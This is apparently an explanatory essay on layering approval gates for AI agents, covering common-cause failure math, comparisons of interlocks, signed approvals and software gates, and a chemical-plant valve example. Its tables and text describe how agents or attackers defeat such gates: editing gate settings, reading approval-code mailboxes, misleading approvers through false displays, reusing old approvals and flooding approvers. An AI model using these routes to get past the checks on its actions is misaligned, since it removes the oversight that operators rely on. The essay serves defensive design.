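If a model can refuse a payment but only the owner can approve it, a bad payment has to get past two safeguards. This is *defense in depth*, the use of several safeguards so that no single failure lets harm through. A diagram in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) shows the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where something can pass through the stack only if the holes in every slice line up.

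AI developers increasingly layer safeguards this way, for example by adding input and output filters to a model already trained for safety. But attackers still get past these safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The number of layers is a poor measure of how much protection they give. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail together, that happens one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. The paper is about methods for making AI models safe, but the same arithmetic applies to approval gates.

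### The beta factor

Most real safeguards fall between these extremes. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics, describes such cases with a *beta factor*, β, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause it shares with the other components.

Suppose two gates each fail with probability *p*. Of this, β*p* comes from the common cause and (1 − β)*p* from faults in the gate itself. A bad action gets through if both gates happen to have their own faults at once, or if the common cause disables them both:

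P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*.

With *p* = 0.01, the results are:

| Arrangement | Chance that every gate fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent gates | 0.0001 |
| Two gates with β = 0.1 | About 0.0011 |
| Three gates with β = 0.1 | About 0.0010 |
| Two gates with β = 0.1, plus an independent gate that fails one time in ten | About 0.0001 |

A common cause behind only a tenth of the failures makes the pair fail about eleven times as often. Adding a third gate that shares the cause barely helps, while adding a much less reliable gate that doesn't share it cuts the failure rate tenfold. Dung and Mai similarly think AI safety research should often favor methods that fail in different conditions from the rest, even if those methods fail more often.

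The third gate helps so little partly because the model assumes that a common cause always disables every gate, when in practice it may leave one working. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* also lists the assumption that all components are identical, but a phone app and a sandbox are not. The formula is therefore better for seeing which factors matter than for predicting a failure rate.

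A β of 0.1 is realistic for plant equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where the industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. They concluded that earlier predictions for duplicated safety equipment may have been too optimistic. The rates differed a good deal between sites, and some sites had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment. The values also depend on how a common-cause failure is defined, and Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that there is still no generally accepted definition.

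Regular testing helps against a common cause even where another gate doesn't. A hidden fault lasts until someone finds it, so the risk depends on the time between tests, *T*. exida, a functional safety company, gives a simplified formula for two components, either of which can do the job:

average chance that both are out of action = (λ₁*T*)²/3 + λ₂*T*/2.

Here λ₁ is the rate of each component's own failures and λ₂ is the rate of common-cause failures. Halving *T* quarters the first term and halves the second. A company could test its approval gate every day by submitting a harmless action that the gate should hold back.

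All of this describes random faults. An attacker looks for the common cause and exploits it. If one password controls both gates, someone who has it can turn off both, however rarely they fail by accident. The important probability is then the attacker's chance of getting the password, which the gates' failure rates don't measure.

### What software gates have in common

Layers of software tend to have the same few things in common:

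| Common cause | How it defeats several layers | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Same machine | An agent that takes over the computer can answer the prompt and change the sandbox | A check on another computer or at the service |
| Same account | The agent can edit the gate's settings, or read the mailbox that receives the codes | A separate account that the agent can't use |
| Same administrator | One person can raise the limit, replace the approver and edit the log | A second person for changes, and a log kept elsewhere |
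| Same vendor update | One faulty or malicious update changes every layer from that vendor | Layers from different vendors, updated at different times |
| Same display | Every approver reads the same false description | A second screen that gets the action from another source |

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) reports that attackers have compromised trusted vendors' software updates, and that logins shared between office and plant networks have helped intruders move from one to the other. An update can also change a gate without any attack. When auto mode became Claude Code's default in August 2026, a model took over many decisions from users who hadn't chosen a setting.

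A test by Kodathala and colleagues shows the danger of a shared display. All 15 model approvers accepted the email with the hidden recipient when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the trusted card. Requiring approval from all 15 models would have protected a company against this email no better than requiring it from one.

Models can also make the same mistakes when nobody misleads them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, wrote 48 versions of one program. The versions still had substantial failures in common. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favors models similar to itself. A second AI reviewer may well catch some errors, but it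 shouldn't count as an independent gate just because it comes from another company.

### Three designs compared

The table compares a hardware interlock, an approval signed on a separate device with an attested key, and a gate made of several software layers, such as a permission prompt, a sandbox and a model that screens actions. Cells marked "argument" rest on reasoning, without a test, proof or documented case.

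| | Hardware interlock | Signed and attested approval | Layered software gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with settings access | Changing it takes someone at the equipment, but staff at the plant hit by Triton had left the key in "program" | Anyone who can enroll a key can approve, according to the formal model of ASU | One option turns off the prompts in Claude Code |
| Software fault | The Therac-20's interlocks limited the harm from an error that killed patients on the Therac-25 | ASU refused calls that had changed since approval, but its own code may have bugs | In four of eight audited gates, an approved action could change before it ran |
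| Compromised agent machine | Holds if no message can operate it (argument) | Holds in theory if the device has sound links to the person and the service | No guarantee if every layer is on that machine, as Breckenridge and colleagues proved |
| False display | Still blocks what it measures, but doesn't reveal the mismatch (argument) | Bybit's signers approved a transfer that their interface described falsely | Dialogs in several coding tools named one file while the change went to another |
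| Reuse of an old approval | A switch stays on until someone turns it back, like the key at the Triton plant | ASU blocked every reuse, using an online record | In five audited gates, an approval worked again after a return to an earlier state |
| Tired approver | A fixed limit needs nobody's attention (argument) | A careless approval is still valid, and flooding beat ASU in 45% to 60% of simulated attacks | Auto mode blocked 89% of planted commands, while human testers refused 13.6% |
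| Cost and speed | Acts at once (argument), but fitting PALs to weapons in Europe took over a decade | ASU added milliseconds, plus the person's time | Cheapest to add, since it needs no new equipment (argument) |
| Proof afterwards | Little, because a plain switch doesn't record who used it (argument) | Anyone with the public key can check what the device signed | No audited framework produces a record that outsiders can verify |

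Counting the favorable cells in each column wouldn't show which design is best, because the cells come from different machines and different kinds of evidence. The evidence for interlocks comes largely from accidents, while the evidence for signed approvals comes mostly from proofs and a prototype. Much of the software column describes particular products, which may improve with the next release.

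The main trade-off is between how hard a gate is to remove and how much of the action it covers. An interlock is hard to remove because someone has to alter the equipment in person, but it responds to only one or two conditions, such as a pressure or the position of a turntable. The release-consent wire on an aircraft transmits consent but doesn't identify the target. An interlock also needs something physical to act on, so it can't check the recipients of an email. For digital actions, the nearest equivalent is to keep the password or card number on a service the agent can't control.

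A signature can cover every detail of an action, down to the account number, but it has no effect until some component checks it and refuses to act without it. It also doesn't show that the person saw the right details. Kodathala and colleagues call binding, which ties the signature to the action, the dependable half of approval, and trusted rendering, which shows the person the correct details, the fragile half. They assume enforcement, but in a plant or a company, keeping the gateway sound may take most of the effort.

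### A valve change in a plant

These strengths and weaknesses are different enough that the designs work well together. Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI agent to suggest adjustments. The agent runs on the company's business network and works with data exported from the plant. It calculates that opening a feed valve from 30% to 40% would increase output. The change could go through these steps:

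1. The agent submits a proposal with fixed fields: the valve, its present position and the new position. It has no direct connection to the plant's controllers.
2. A gateway on a separate computer compares the proposal with limits set by the plant's engineers, such as a maximum change of ten percentage points. It rejects anything outside them.
3. The gateway builds a card from the fields and adds the current pressure, taken from an instrument the agent can't adjust. The card appears on the operator's approval device, which could be a phone with an app like Countersign.
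4. The operator approves. The device signs a digest of the valve, both positions, a one-time number and an expiry time five minutes away.
5. The gateway checks the signature, confirms that the valve is still at 30%, marks the approval as used and sends the command. The controller accepts commands only from the gateway and the operators' own console.
6. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, a separate safety system with its own sensor and shutoff valve stops the feed, whatever anyone has approved.

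If an attacker takes over the agent's computer and proposes 90%, the gateway rejects the proposal. If the attacker proposes 40% when the pressure is already high, the operator can see the pressure and refuse. If a tired operator approves anyway, the safety system stops the feed before the vessel reaches a dangerous pressure, and the plant loses some production.

Only the operator's judgment could stop a harmful change that stays within every limit, such as one that spoils a batch without raising the pressure. The gateway is another weak point, because it builds the card, checks the signature and sends the command. If someone took it over, only the controller's own limits and the safety system would still protect the plant. The plant would depend much less on the gateway if the controller checked the signature itself. Many older plants can't easily do this because, as CISA notes, their equipment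 often relies on proprietary, insecure protocols and may stay in service for decades.

The operator could instead type the approved change into the console. This avoids a network path from the gateway to the controller, but it loses the binding between the approval and the change, because a person who approved 40% can type 50%.

The plant also has to look for common causes of failure. If the card and the safety system use the same model of pressure sensor on the same pipe connection, a blockage could make both read low. The operator would then approve a dangerous change, and the safety system would fail to stop it. Hauge and colleagues suggested a β of 15% for process sensors of this kind. A different type of sensor with its own connection should lower that share. The engineers' limits also need protection, such as a rule that two people must sign any change and a log on a computer that neither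 signer runs.

CISA and its partners recommended in 2025 that plants set thresholds for returning to conventional automation when an AI system performs badly. In this example, the gateway could stop accepting proposals after operators had refused several in a day. The agencies also warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of plant control. An approval step adds further delay, so this arrangement suits occasional adjustments, and the existing controllers should keep handling anything that changes from second to second.

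### Cost and delay

Critics of strict gates usually object that they delay urgent action. In April 2026, CISA and other US agencies made a related point about *zero trust*, the practice of checking every access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. They wrote that applying office-style versions of it across industrial systems is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Plants often run continuously and tolerate little disruption, so there are few opportunities to update and test their systems. The agencies were writing about security controls in general, but a process that can't pause for an update may not be able to wait for an absent approver either. The US Navy kept coded locks off its weapons at sea for a similar reason.

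Extra gates make this problem worse. If two approvers are required and each is independently unreachable 5% of the time, a legitimate action has to wait in nearly 10% of cases. With three approvers it waits in about 14%. Common causes of absence reduce these delays, even though common causes weaken security. When every component has to work, exida notes, a higher β lowers the calculated chance of failure because the outages tend to coincide. Two approvers in the same office are absent together more often, so they block fewer actions overall, but they are also easier to mislead together.

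Designers can avoid much of the delay by requiring approval to start or increase an operation, but not to stop it. Anyone should be able to press an emergency stop, while restarting the machine can wait for permission. In the plant example, the safety system closes the feed without approval, and only opening the valve further requires it. This works only where stopping is safe. A water utility or a ship under missile attack needs an emergency override instead.

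The added cost of an interlock is easiest to justify where a software error could injure someone. The FDA and OSHA both refused to accept software as the only protection in such cases. By contrast, Anthropic recommends a software gate, auto mode, for everyday coding.

Signed approvals fall between these. Kodathala and colleagues consider the overhead of binding low enough for general use. Whether a second device is worth its cost depends mostly on how likely the agent is to take over the machine it runs on. An owner who doesn't know how likely that is could reasonably decide by the size of the possible loss.

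Some evidence suggests that a strict gate need not interrupt people constantly. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, ASU completed all 97 harmless tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. But the approvers were simulated and always available, so the result doesn't show how long a real owner would keep the agent waiting.

Delay can also weaken security indirectly. Dung and Mai describe a *safety tax*, the money or performance lost by making a system safe, and argue that the higher it is, the more tempted people are to avoid it. With an approval gate, people could avoid the tax by switching the gate off. If operators have to wait ten minutes for permission to make routine valve changes, they will probably ask for a permanent exemption, and it may cover dangerous changes too.
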